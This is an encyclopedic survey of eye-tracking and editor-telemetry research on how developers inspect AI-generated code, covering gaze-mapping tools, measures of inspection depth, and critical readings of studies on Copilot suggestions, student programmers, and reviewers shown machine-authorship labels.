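# Eye-tracking and telemetry studies of how developers read AI-generated code

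## How eye trackers and editor logs measure the reading of code

Eye-tracking and telemetry studies of AI-generated code record how developers read the code and how often they skip it. The code comes from tools that run on large language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text and source code. These tools, such as the widely used editor add-on GitHub Copilot, write new code from the lines already in a file or from a description in plain English. The code may fail to run, give wrong results or do something other than what the developer wanted, so developers have to check it, and the studies investigate how thoroughly they do.

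Researchers have often studied how developers read code through surveys, interviews and recordings of people at work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* that these methods suffer from faulty recall and observer bias. Eye trackers and telemetry provide more direct evidence. An eye tracker records where on the screen a person looks. Telemetry is an automatic log of typing, clicks and commands, recorded here in the integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which developers write, run and debug code.

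### Suggestions and finished changes

Generated code reaches developers in two situations. In the first, a tool such as Copilot can show an inline suggestion, which is grey code at the cursor, while the developer types. The developer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. A suggestion may complete one line or span many. It usually appears while the developer is thinking about something else, and they have only a short pause to inspect it.

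In the other situation, the code is complete before the developer starts reading it. Tang and colleagues recreated this in a laboratory by having Copilot fill in the missing parts of three small Java projects, using prompts chosen to produce bugs. The generated blocks were some tens of lines long, and 28 participants had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands over many steps, creates the same situation on a larger scale. The developer receives a finished change, often as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Reading it can take many minutes and is mixed with editing and test runs. Some developers let an agent's edits go through without approving each diff, a practice known as auto-accept, so researchers have no moment of decision to time.

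An inline suggestion has a clear start and end, so it is easy to time, but it is so brief and moves around so much that gaze on it is hard to capture. A finished block of code stays available for as long as the developer wants, but reading it has no clear start or end because people leave the code and come back to it.

### From infrared light to fixations

Human vision is sharp only in a small area, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, so a person reading code has to move their eyes from place to place. An eye tracker records these movements. *A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* (Grabinger, Al Madi and colleagues, 2025), a guide by fifteen researchers in the field, describes the usual method. The device shines infrared light at the eye, which produces a bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface. When the eye turns, the position of this reflection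 relative to the centre of the pupil changes, and software uses that change to calculate where the person is looking.

The calculation needs calibration because eyes, glasses and room lighting vary. The participant looks at a series of known points, commonly 5, 9 or 13, and the software calculates how the reflections correspond to places on the screen. The researcher then checks the remaining error and either accepts the calibration or repeats it. Accuracy is highest near the calibration points.

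The tracker then delivers a stream of readings, each with a screen position and a time. Webcam trackers take 30 to 60 readings a second (30 to 60 hertz, or Hz), research devices take up to 1,200, and 300 is a common setting. Tang and colleagues recorded at 60 Hz, or one reading about every 17 milliseconds. At that rate, a look of 200 milliseconds produces 12 readings, enough to recognise it and time it fairly well. An eye movement lasting 50 milliseconds produces only three, so the recording shows the eye's path only crudely. A rate of 60 Hz is still enough to tell whether someone looked at a block of code at all. In *Investigating the Feasibility of Conducting Webcam-Based Eye-Tracking Studies in Code Comprehension*, Fang, Wallace and colleagues (2026) examined whether webcams could be used for such studies, partly because it is difficult to recruit participants for laboratory sessions.

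Position errors cause more trouble than timing errors. During a session the calibration degrades, the light changes or the participant shifts in the chair, and the recorded gaze point drifts from the true one. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, an error of half a degree moves the point by about five millimetres. That is close to the height of a line of code at an ordinary font size, so the tracker may record a gaze on the wrong instruction. As precautions, Tang and colleagues calibrated before each of the three tasks, set the font to 20 points, used the same ceiling light with doors and windows closed, and asked participants to avoid large head movements.

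Software can also move drifted points back to the line where they probably belong. Many of these algorithms assume that people read from left to right and from top to bottom, but programmers jump back and forth between lines. Grabinger and colleagues report that algorithms specialised for code do better than those for prose, but that most are still less than 70% accurate. Because correction by hand takes a great deal of time, *Automated Fixation Error Correction to Support Eye Tracking Studies on Source Code* explores automating it. A finding about gaze on a single line or word of generated code therefore deserves more caution than one about a block of ten lines.

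Software extracts fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the fast movements between fixations, from the raw readings. One common algorithm, I-DT, looks for readings that stay within a small area for a minimum time. Another, I-VT, counts readings as part of a fixation while the gaze moves more slowly than a set speed. Tang and colleagues used a rule specific to code, which defines a fixation as a gaze of more than 200 milliseconds on the same token. A token is the smallest unit of code, such as a name, an operator or a bracket. Shorter glances are not counted under this rule, and longer ones can be missed if noise in the signal moves the recorded point back and forth between two neighbouring tokens.

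Researchers then group fixations by area of interest, a region of the screen such as a token, a line or a whole function. Fixation time is the total duration of all fixations on a region. Other common measures are the number of fixations, their average duration, the distance the eye jumps between them, and the order in which it visits the regions.

### Finding the code under the gaze

To use a screen position from an eye tracker, a researcher has to know which code was displayed there at that moment. Many experiments have used still pictures of code because they make this simple. Developers doing real work scroll, switch files and edit, so the tools for studying them use an editor plug-in that looks up the code at each position as it arrives.

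CodeGRITS is one such plug-in, for JetBrains editors. Tang, An and colleagues explain in *CodeGRITS* that it first computes where the gaze falls relative to the top left corner of the visible code. The editor supplies the line and column at that position, and its parser supplies the token. CodeGRITS then moves up the syntax tree, the parser's nested representation of the program, to find the structures that contain the token. In a sample record from the laboratory study, a participant's gaze stayed for 286 milliseconds, or 18 readings, on the name *printSummaryView* in line 26. The record also shows that the name is part of a call inside the method *setupAnimals* of the class *ZooSystem*. Researchers can therefore use one recording to total the gaze on the name, the method or the class. CodeGRITS works only with Tobii trackers, and it cannot map gaze on menus or on the console, the pane that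 displays a program's output.

iTrace, a research infrastructure that has been in use for longer, divides the work. A core program communicates with the tracker, and separate plug-ins for Eclipse, Visual Studio, the JetBrains editors and others do the mapping. Rohrs, Kozak and colleagues (2026), in *iTrace-Chrome*, add a plug-in for the Chrome browser. It works on the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's live internal description of everything on a page, and so it can identify the element under the gaze even when the layout changes. It supports GitHub's pull request pages, on which developers review a proposed change before it joins a project. That makes it a natural instrument for watching people review an agent's finished work. Every further type of page needs its own script, and researchers have to run the fixation detection for web pages themselves.

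Editing a file can move code to different lines, so gaze recorded by line number may no longer match the text. In an example from *gazel*, by Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues, someone looks at the name *frequency* on line 71 and later inserts a new line at line 66. Software that looks up line 71 in the edited file finds blank space, and the look at the name is lost from the data. *gazel*, which extends iTrace, saves the original file and a log of every insertion and deletion, and uses them to rebuild the file as it stood at each moment. It also gives each token a permanent number, so that gaze on the token before and after an edit goes into one total. Accepting an AI suggestion is also an edit, and it often changes several lines at once.

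The same work shows that a high sampling rate does not guarantee complete data. Fakhoury and colleagues sent simulated gaze readings to several plug-ins and counted how many each one kept. Their own plug-in, for the editor Atom, kept all of them at 60 to 120 Hz and over 99.7% at rates up to 2,000 Hz. The iTrace plug-in for Visual Studio kept 64% at 60 Hz and 3% at 2,000 Hz, because each lookup in that editor took too long. But the Atom plug-in ignores gaze that coincides with an edit, which can leave a small gap when a developer accepts a suggestion.

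These methods are not enough for a suggestion that the developer ignores. The grey text is an overlay that can vanish without ever entering the file, so a tool that looks in the file finds nothing to match with the gaze. The experiment in *How Readable is Model-generated Code* (2022) used a purpose-built tool because Copilot was available only in VS Code, which iTrace did not yet support. The tool drew an area of interest around each token on the screen, including Copilot's grey code, and tested whether each fixation fell inside one.

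PosEyeDOM (Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz, 2026) is a more general solution, a Chrome extension for the web version of VS Code. It reads the DOM continuously to log the position, text and timing of every suggestion, and infers whether the developer accepted it. It turns the data into labelled areas of interest that move with the suggestion when the page scrolls. Rohrs and colleagues, who built a competing tool, note that PosEyeDOM works only on github.dev pages and only with the EyeLink Portable Duo tracker. Studies of suggestions in desktop editors therefore need a different tool.

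Some newer tools also pass gaze data to an AI assistant. Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025) tested one in *GazeCopilot*, and Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) built another, described in *GAZEAIDE*. Albarazi and colleagues caution that their tool's records of visited lines estimate exposure, not understanding.

### What an editor log contains

An editor log is a list of timed events. CodeGRITS logs when a developer accepts Copilot's code, runs the program, jumps to a name's declaration, pastes, types or scrolls, including what they type and how far they scroll. It also stores the full text of a file whenever the developer opens, edits or closes it. A researcher can work out from these entries that a developer accepted a suggestion, changed two names in it, deleted a line and ran the program. *CodeWatcher* (2025) is more specialised and extracts data on AI suggestions, their acceptance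 and the later reuse of the code.

Logs also yield decision time, the time from a suggestion's appearance to the developer's next action. Some log studies call this "dwell time", a term that eye-tracking papers often use for fixation time. The two measures can differ, because a developer can leave a suggestion on screen for ten seconds without looking at it. Verification time is broader than both and includes all the time a developer spends checking a piece of generated code, before and after accepting it. Logs don't record it directly, so the researcher has to decide which later stretches of work count as checking.

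Tang and colleagues sorted the behaviour they recorded in the laboratory into eleven kinds. Eight came from the log, including typing, scrolling, switching files, running the program and using the debugger. Only the eye tracker could detect the other three, which were reading code, reading comments and reading the task instructions. In a log, all reading looks like a pause, during which the developer may have been studying the code, planning the next function or answering a message. CodeGRITS also doesn't record anything that happens outside the editor, such as a browser search, or mark when a developer has finished fixing a bug. For these gaps, it offers a screen recorder and a function for labelling activities.

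Software can collect editor logs from thousands of developers during ordinary work, whereas eye-tracking experiments often rely on small samples of college students, as Grabinger and colleagues acknowledge. Most participants in the laboratory study that used CodeGRITS were also students, and eight of the 28 had used Copilot before.

### Levels of inspection depth

"Inspecting" code can mean anything from glimpsing it to testing it carefully. Inspection depth is a five-level scale of how far the developer got.

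| Level | Meaning | Evidence from gaze | Evidence from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On screen | The code stood in the visible part of the display | Not needed | Suggestion shown, file open, scroll position |
| Looked at | The eye rested on some part of it | At least one fixation | None |
| Read through | The eye covered all or nearly all of it | Fixations spread over its lines | None |
| Understood | The reader could explain what it does | Indirect signs only | None |
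| Checked against what was wanted | The reader compared the code or its output with the task | Movement between code and task description | Test runs, debugger steps, corrections |

Acceptance is the easiest event for editor logs to record, but it proves only that the code was on screen. In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz found that developers never looked at about half of the suggestions they received. An eye tracker can reliably show whether a developer looked at a suggestion. It is less decisive about whether they read the code through, because there is no obvious threshold for reading. A competent reader can skip a closing bracket or a familiar opening line and miss nothing, so requiring a fixation on every token would be too strict, while requiring one per line may be too lenient.

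Eye trackers and editor logs do not measure whether a developer understands the code. To find that out, a researcher has to ask the developer questions about the code or have the developer explain it. Gaze data offers ambiguous hints at most. For example, a long fixation may mean that the reader is processing the code deeply or is stuck.

Eye trackers and editor logs can each provide evidence that developers check whether generated code does what they wanted. Tang and colleagues often saw gaze move between the generated code and the comment that had served as Copilot's prompt, which suggests that developers were comparing the two. A logged test run is firmer evidence that the developer tried the code, but it does not establish that they read the output, which appears in the console, where CodeGRITS cannot map gaze. Developers also don't have to pass through the levels in order. They can run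 a program, see the right answer and keep code they never read. A better result on such a check does not show better understanding, which the developer may need when the code has to change later.

### The eye-mind assumption

Inferring thought from gaze requires assuming that the mind is processing what the eye is looking at. Grabinger and colleagues call this the eye-mind assumption. Tang and colleagues, in their CodeGRITS paper, call it a hypothesis, cite a 1976 paper by Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter for it, and point to supporting studies in psychology and human-computer interaction.

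Fixations don't always match what a developer is thinking about. The mind sometimes wanders while the eyes stay on the code, and the tracker then records fixations that involve no inspection. Peripheral vision gives a general impression of code, so a developer may notice that a suggestion is ten lines long and reject it for that reason without fixating on it. A developer may also look away from a piece of code and go on thinking about it. The same person also reads the same code differently when looking for a bug than when summarising it.

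Even with these failures, gaze is stronger evidence that a developer neglected code than that they read it with care. A developer who never fixated on a forty-line function is very unlikely to have read it, even allowing for peripheral vision and some drift. The conclusion that a developer understood the function because they fixated on it many times is much less secure. To reduce this uncertainty, Grabinger and colleagues recommend combining gaze with other sources, for instance by having participants think aloud. Tang and colleagues added workload questionnaires and interviews to their laboratory sessions.

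### One event, three durations

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A one-line suggestion appears. The developer's eyes rest on it three times, for 0.3 seconds each, and the developer accepts it 1.5 seconds after it appeared. Ten minutes later, the developer rereads the line for 5 seconds.

The fixation time on the suggestion is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 seconds. The decision time is 1.5 seconds. The developer spent the other 0.6 seconds on saccades, glances elsewhere and moving a finger to the key. The verification time is 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 seconds, if the researcher counts the whole wait before acceptance as checking. The largest figure is about seven times the smallest, although all three come from the same developer and line of code.

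The instruments also miss different parts of the event. A log that stops at acceptance leaves out the rereading, and a log that continues shows five seconds without any entry. An eye tracker that runs for the whole session captures the rereading, but its software adds those fixations to the first three only if it can link the accepted line to the grey text that preceded it. The measured fixation time also depends on the minimum duration that counts as a fixation. If the three looks had lasted 180 milliseconds each, a 200-millisecond threshold would have reduced the fixation time before acceptance to zero, but the decision time would still have been 1.5 seconds.

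## Eye-tracking of inline suggestions while developers program

Tarek Alakmeh and Thomas Fritz of the University of Zurich and Sarah D'Angelo of Google presented *An Eye for AI* at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. They describe it as the first in-depth eye-tracking study of how developers interact with AI code suggestions. They recorded the gaze of 35 professional developers and students during programming sessions. They also logged the suggestions, what the participants did with them and how the participants edited their code. They could therefore tell whether a developer had looked at each suggestion and whether the developer had used it.

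Participants never looked at about half of the suggestions. They left over 75% of the ones they did look at unused, and a look lasted about 0.9 seconds on average.

### A hundred suggestions

At these rates, a developer who is shown 100 suggestions looks at about 50 of them and leaves more than 37 of those 50 unused. At 0.9 seconds each, the 50 looks take 45 seconds. If looks at used and unused code are equally long, about 34 of those seconds are spent on unused code.

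The main concern of Alakmeh and colleagues is that each suggestion is a "micro-interruption" that disrupts the developer's flow. Thirty-four seconds per hundred suggestions is not much time, so their argument depends on the effort of dropping a thought and picking it up again. Fixation time on the suggestion doesn't capture most of that effort, which comes after the developer looks away.

Not looking at half of the suggestions is weak evidence of carelessness. A suggestion that a developer neither looks at nor accepts never enters the program, so nobody needs to inspect it. Developers may also have little chance to look, because someone who types steadily can dismiss several suggestions within a single line of code.

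Accepting a suggestion without looking at it is more serious, and the three results do not establish how often developers do this. The figure of fewer than 13 includes only suggestions that developers both saw and used, so it excludes any they accepted unseen. The study's *Replication Package* (2026) contains its data and scripts, and a companion web app plays back the recorded sessions. The published percentages already link gaze to use, so other researchers should be able to count the suggestions accepted unseen and to time looks at accepted and rejected ones separately.

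Eye-tracking data also doesn't always show clearly whether a developer looked at a suggestion. The grey text starts at the cursor, where developers often look anyway, so a fixation on their own typing can count as a look at the suggestion. Tracker drift makes this harder to tell, especially for one-line suggestions, because their area of interest is only one line tall.

### What a developer can read in 0.9 seconds

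An average look of 0.9 seconds consists of roughly three fixations. In Naser Al Madi's 2022 experiment, described in *How Readable is Model-generated Code*, when students working with Copilot fixated on a token only once, that fixation lasted 282 milliseconds on average. Three such fixations take about 0.84 seconds, and two saccades of about 30 milliseconds each bring the total to 0.9.

The Python line `total = sum(item.price for item in cart)` has twelve tokens, counting brackets and dots. A developer's eye might stop only on *sum*, *price* and *cart*, with sharp vision also covering some of the text around each stop. Those three stops can be enough to recognise the line if the developer was about to write it. They would be less useful for noticing that the line ignores how many of each item the customer is buying, because the text contains no quantity to look at and the developer has to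 remember that the task requires one.

Three fixations leave most of a ten-line suggestion outside sharp vision. The developer can see how long it is, pick out a few names and decide that it looks wrong or promising. On the scale of inspection depth, a look of this length may count as reading a single line through, but it counts only as looking at a longer block.

In Al Madi's sessions with Copilot, students looked at each token for an average of 585 milliseconds in total. At that rate, 0.9 seconds would cover one and a half tokens. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 585 milliseconds built up over a 20-minute session in which students came back to the same code. Still, they suggest that most of the reading of a line happens outside the brief time when it is a grey suggestion.

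### An average made up mostly of unused code

The average of 0.9 seconds covers used and unused suggestions together. More than three quarters of the looks ended without the developer using the code, so the unused suggestions dominate the average. If exactly a quarter of the suggestions were used, the relation would be:

0.9 = 0.25 × (average look at used code) + 0.75 × (average look at unused code)

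Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The table lists five, along with the number of fixations that would fit in the time spent looking at used code.

| Average look at unused code | Average look at used code | Fixations on used code, at 0.28 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | 0.3 s | 1 |
| 0.9 s | 0.9 s | 3 |
| 0.7 s | 1.5 s | 5 |
| 0.5 s | 2.1 s | 7 or 8 |
| 0.3 s | 2.7 s | 9 or 10 |

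Developers actually used less than a quarter of the suggestions, which widens the range further. If they used only 15% of the suggestions they looked at and spent half a second on each of the others, they would have looked at each used suggestion for about 3.2 seconds on average.

Developers could plausibly look at accepted suggestions for either more or less time than rejected ones. A developer can reject a suggestion after one fixation on a wrong name, but accepting it responsibly means checking all of it, which would make looks at accepted code longer. Looks at accepted code would be shorter if developers quickly recognize and accept a line they already had in mind, but puzzle for several seconds over an unfamiliar suggestion before rejecting it.

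The average is therefore good evidence that suggestions get little attention overall, but weak evidence of how much attention developers give to the ones they accept. It also doesn't measure reading after acceptance, when the grey text has become ordinary code. Editor logs, covered in a later section, provide decision times for much larger samples but don't record where the developer was looking.

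### Copilot compared with a human partner

Al Madi's experiment, the earliest gaze study in this section, compared Copilot with a human partner. In pair programming, one person (the driver) types while the other (the navigator) watches for defects and thinks about alternatives. GitHub marketed Copilot as an AI pair programmer, so Al Madi had students write code under three conditions: with Copilot, as the driver with a human partner, and as the navigator with a human partner.

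The 21 participants were computer science students with between one and eight years of programming experience. Some were still in their first course, and others had completed several internships. Their task was to write a text version of Minesweeper in Python, which none of them had done before. Each worked with Copilot for 20 minutes, 10 as driver and 10 as navigator, in random order. An EyeLink 1000 Plus tracker took 1,000 readings a second, and a chin rest kept the student's head in place. Al Madi discarded recordings that were corrupt or had errors above 1.5 degrees, which affected some of the students who wore glasses, and analysed the gaze of the remaining 15.

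| Average per token | Copilot | Driver | Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Total fixation time | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| First fixation | 273 ms | 284 ms | 279 ms |
| Fixation on tokens fixated only once | 282 ms | 292 ms | 281 ms |

Students spent 16% less time on a token with Copilot than as driver, and 12% less than as navigator. Most of the difference came from making fewer fixations (12% and 10% fewer, respectively), as individual fixations were nearly as long in all three conditions. The differences were statistically significant for the first three measures, but not for the fourth at the strict threshold that Al Madi used.

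Al Madi concluded that programmers give less visual attention to code from Copilot, and suggested that this may be due to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it.

### Whether the students were complacent

Some of Al Madi's other results support this interpretation. They give little sign that the code was easier to read, which could otherwise explain why the students looked at it less. Five programmers who did not know where the code came from rated 20 snippets for readability from 0 to 4. The average was 2.1 for the Copilot and navigator sessions and 2.4 for the driver sessions, and the differences were not significant. On Halstead difficulty, a score based on the operators and operands in a program, the Copilot code was significantly harder than the code that students wrote as drivers, and harder code should attract more gaze.

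Al Madi also saw some participants accept suggestions with "little to no inspection", and some suggestions were so long that students had to scroll to see them in full. These observations are more direct evidence of complacency than the averages in the table, but Al Madi does not report how many students they involved.

The averages compare whole sessions, and those for Copilot sessions combine generated code with code that the student typed. This could hide a larger effect. If half of the tokens came from Copilot, and students spent the same 696 milliseconds on their own tokens as when driving, they would have spent only 474 on the generated ones. But students might equally have looked less at every token, including their own, for a reason unrelated to trust.

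One such reason is the amount of code. After Al Madi adjusted for session length, students had produced 19 logical lines with Copilot, compared with 11 as driver and 15 as navigator. More code in the same time leaves less time for each piece. Multiplying the lines by the fixation time per token gives a crude index of how much students looked at code per minute. The index is about 45% higher with Copilot than for the driver and 12% higher than for the navigator. The exact percentages mean little because they assume that lines contain similar numbers of tokens in all sessions and that the averages cover all tokens. The calculation does show that students could have spent more time looking at code with Copilot and still have looked less at each token.

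Typing may explain another part of the difference. People often watch the words they type, so drivers look at each token as they type it. Students don't do this when Copilot inserts ten tokens at once, but that does not necessarily mean they check the tokens less. Navigators are a better comparison because they do not type. They still looked at tokens for longer than students with Copilot did, but they also had the job of watching for defects, and the code appeared at the speed of their partner's typing.

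The different session lengths are harder to interpret. Students have 19 more minutes to look at a token written in the first minute of a 20-minute session, compared with nine in a 10-minute session. The extra time should have raised Copilot's average, which makes its lower figure more striking. But a longer session also produces a longer file, and students have to scroll away from the older parts.

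The reported statistical significance is also doubtful. First fixations differed by six milliseconds between Copilot and navigator sessions, yet the test gave p < 0.001. With only 15 students, so small a difference is unlikely to reach that level unless the test counted each token as a separate observation. They can easily produce thousands of tokens, but those tokens are not independent, because a slow reader is slow on most of them. A test that ignores this exaggerates how certain the result is. It would be safer to compare each student's averages across the two conditions, or to use a statistical model that allows for differences between people.

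Measurement error also matters when the unit is a single token. The limit of 1.5 degrees corresponds to roughly three lines of code. Al Madi reduced the error by shifting all the fixations in a recording by the same amount, which does not correct for drift that changed during the session. These errors probably affected all three conditions, so they are more likely to have obscured differences between conditions than to have created them.

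Finally, the averages may leave out the code that students inspected least. First-fixation duration exists only for tokens that received a fixation. If the averages for total time and number of fixations also cover only those tokens, a block that a student accepted without looking at it would not lower them.

In the experiment, 15 students looked somewhat less at each token when they worked with Copilot. Complacency is a plausible explanation, but they may also have looked less because there was more code or because they typed less of it. Analyzing Copilot's tokens separately from the students' own would distinguish between these explanations better than a larger sample would.

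### Students who could ignore suggestions

Averages also hide differences between people. *The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) studied 21 students in a first programming course at a small American university and found that AI tools helped some of them while others got into more trouble. The students had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that reads a series of numbers and determines whether more of them are positive or negative. They used VS Code with Copilot, could also ask ChatGPT, and thought aloud as they worked.

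The researchers used gaze to help interpret what each student was doing. A Tobii tracker below the screen recorded the students' eyes, and its software drew each fixation onto a video of the session as a red circle that grew with the length of the fixation. Two researchers watched these videos while labelling observers' notes. The circles showed them how long a student looked at something, even if the student never mentioned it. The two labelled the first four sessions separately and compared their labels until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Then they divided up the remaining sessions.

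All but one of the students completed a working program, in 17 minutes on average. They accepted between 10% and 53% of Copilot's suggestions. The students who worked quickly used the tools to produce code they already intended to write, and could ignore inline suggestions that were unhelpful or wrong. Others struggled and often thought they had done better than they had, which Prather and colleagues call an illusion of competence. Ten of the 21 students showed at least one difficulty in monitoring and directing their own thinking. Nine of these had difficulties already identified in a study that predates such tools, such as a false sense of progress. Eight had difficulties that appeared only with the tools, which the researchers labelled Interruption, Mislead and Progression.

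These results suggest that looking at few suggestions could be a sign of competence. A student who has a plan and ignores a wrong suggestion is using attention well, while reading every suggestion may be a sign of having no plan. It is also risky to treat an average acceptance rate as typical of anyone, because one student in a class of beginners accepted five times as large a share of suggestions as another.

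The study is limited evidence of how beginners inspect suggestions. The students talked as they worked, and having to comment on a suggestion can make a person read it more carefully. Their professor, one of the researchers, had also used Copilot in class from the first day and discussed cases in which it was wrong, so they may have been more wary than other beginners. The correlation between the students' grades and the new difficulties was moderate, at −0.50. With 21 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to −0.09, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

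### Gaze over a whole session with a chat assistant

Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, measured a larger group of 34 students in Bari and 26 in Copenhagen. Participants requested code from ChatGPT (4o-mini) in a pane beside the editor and did not receive inline suggestions. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about Copilot-style suggestions, but it tests whether AI help changes how people look at the screen while programming.

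Each student completed two Java tasks of up to 20 minutes, one with ChatGPT and one without. One task involved choosing a phone's internet connection, and the other involved handling purchases in an online shop. The researchers varied which task students did first and whether they used ChatGPT in the first or second task. They presented the tasks mainly as diagrams to make them harder to paste into the chat. An eye tracker took 150 readings a second, and scalp electrodes recorded brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG). In Bari, a wristband also measured heart rate and skin conductance.

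The researchers calculated the number of fixations, average fixation duration and blink rate in overlapping 60-second windows. They expected longer fixations without AI, because students would have to study the diagrams and construct the program themselves. They also expected fewer blinks, since people blink less when they read demanding material on a screen.

The number and duration of fixations did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Students made an estimated 4.9 more fixations per window with ChatGPT, with a standard error of 9.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 fewer to 23 more. People make around three fixations a second, or fewer than 200 a minute, so the experiment rules out a dramatic change but not one of 10%. The estimated difference in fixation duration was 0.00 seconds, with a standard error of 0.01. The experiment was not precise enough to detect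 a difference of 0.011 seconds, the largest Al Madi found in the length of first fixations, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

Blinking did differ, but only in the second task, where students with ChatGPT blinked more often. Burelli and colleagues take this as a sign that these students were less engaged. In the first task but not the second, EEG recordings also showed a lower ratio of two kinds of brain wave with ChatGPT, and this ratio usually rises with mental effort. The researchers consider both results consistent with students handing part of the work to the model.

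The evidence from blinking is weaker than it may seem here. Blink rate did not differ between conditions over the two tasks together. The effects in the two tasks did not differ significantly from each other either, so the data do not establish that ChatGPT affected blinking in only one of them. The analysis of the second task alone compares students who used ChatGPT with different students who did not, so it loses the main advantage of testing everyone in both conditions. The effect was also no longer significant when the researchers accounted for whether students were undergraduates or graduates. Because the software detected blinks as gaps of 200 to 400 milliseconds in the eye tracker's signal, it may have counted some quick glances down at the keyboard as blinks.

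The researchers also compared gaze with the quality of the finished programs. In the middle three minutes of the task, students who blinked more were less likely to produce a high-scoring program with ChatGPT, and more likely to do so without it. If blinking less means reading more intently, this would fit the idea that close reading helps when the code comes from a machine, but it would not explain why the relationship was reversed when students wrote the code themselves. Neither link was significant in the first or last period analysed. The researchers could not estimate a link between the number of fixations and program quality because their statistical model did not produce a stable result.

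The three gaze measures cover the whole screen and do not separate the generated code from the editor, the diagrams and the rest of the chat. A student who spent a minute checking ChatGPT's answer line by line and one who spent it studying the task diagram could have the same number of fixations, with the same average duration. To measure how well students inspected the generated code, the researchers would have to mark it as an area of interest, follow it when the student pasted it into the editor, and add up the gaze on it in both places.

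## Eye-tracking of reviewers who are told that code came from an AI

The Copilot experiment in *How Readable is Model-generated Code* did not establish whether students looked less at the code because a machine had written it or because there was more of it. Researchers can separate these explanations by showing people identical code and changing only the provenance label, which identifies the code as written by a machine or a person. Any difference in how people look at the code is then due to the label and what they associate with it.

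These experiments use code review, in which a developer reads a change that someone else has proposed and decides whether to accept it. Reviewers have finished code to read and little else to do, so researchers can work out how long they spent on it more easily than they can during programming.

### Labels from before Copilot

Two overlapping teams at the University of Michigan ran such experiments in 2020, before Copilot existed. In both, the supposed machine author was an automated program repair tool, which edits faulty code until the failing tests pass. These tools sometimes overfit, meaning that their changes pass the tests without fixing the underlying fault.

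Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, asked ten computer science students to review six bug fixes for jFreeChart, a large Java program for drawing charts. A repair tool wrote two of the fixes and people wrote four, but the researchers randomly attributed three to a tool called jGenProg and three to a developer called David Gilbert. The students had ten minutes to accept or reject each fix and could browse the whole project.

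| Average per review | Machine label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes accepted | 60% | 52% |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 60% |
| Time spent | 348 s | 350 s |
| Number of fixations | 353 | 339 |
| Average fixation | 254 ms | 232 ms |
| Average saccade | 102 pixels | 104 pixels |

None of these differences was significant. But ten students produced only about 30 reviews per label, so the margin of error is about 80 seconds for the time and 25 percentage points for the acceptance rate, and the study would have missed a label effect of 15 seconds of reading.

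The students did spend more time on the repaired class and its methods when the fix was labelled as a person's, and more on the unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as expected) when it was labelled as a machine's. Bertram and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have wanted to check whether a machine's fix was correct, or may have turned to the tests because they found the code harder to read. The students did rate human-labelled fixes higher for readability and style, although they rated machine-labelled fixes higher for overall quality.

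The statistical evidence for this shift is weak. Bertram and colleagues report an interaction between label and screen region with F(1,5) = 2.149 and p < 0.05, but those figures give a p of about 0.2. If 5 is instead the effect's degrees of freedom and the paper omits the error degrees of freedom, p is just under 0.06. A separate test found significantly more gaze on the class and its methods when the code was labeled as human-written, but it also relies on ten people. The shift is plausible but needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

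In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues had 37 students review 60 pull requests in a brain scanner. Each pull request appeared for 25 seconds with a photo of a man, a photo of a woman or a computer avatar as its supposed author. People had written all the changes, which averaged 2.7 lines. Two groups of students saw the same changes attributed to different authors.

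The students accepted 78.0% of the changes with a machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's photo and 84.4% of those with a woman's. Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers are less likely to accept machine-written changes. The differences among the three labels are significant, but most of the variation comes from the higher rate for women. The gap between the machine label and the men's photos is 1.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

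Among the 24 students with usable recordings, the label had no significant effect on the number of fixations, fixation time or saccade length over the whole screen. Students also had little time to read for longer, because they spent an average of 21.7 seconds on a machine-labelled change and the screen moved on after 25 seconds.

In 2020 there was slight evidence that labeling code as machine-written changed where reviewers looked, and no evidence that it changed how long they looked. Neither experiment was well suited to detecting a difference of a few seconds on one block of code.

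### An invented chatbot and 32 practitioners

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, applied the method to large language models and working developers. Their 32 participants came from 20 organisations in two European countries and averaged seven years of industry experience. Twenty were software developers, and the others included testers, data specialists and a security engineer.

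The participants imagined working at a company that let its developers generate code with an internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, as long as they labelled it. The chatbot did not exist, and the researchers had taken all the code from pre-October 2021 versions of two open-source Python projects, to be confident that people had written it. This design is called a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, because people do the work that participants attribute to a machine.

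Each participant reviewed four files of about 77 lines, each presented as a pull request, and had up to ten minutes per file. They read the code on one screen and wrote comments and a decision on another. A 60 Hz eye tracker recorded their gaze on the code, and CodeGRITS matched it to lines and tokens.

The researchers chose seven blocks of code in the four files as areas of interest. The blocks ranged from 2 to 25 lines, and some were complete functions while others were parts of longer ones. A labelled block had a comment above it with the name of the chatbot, a date and time, and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The editor highlighted the comment and the block. The researchers also planted errors and untidy code in the files for reviewers to find, but told the reviewers that nobody would grade their performance.

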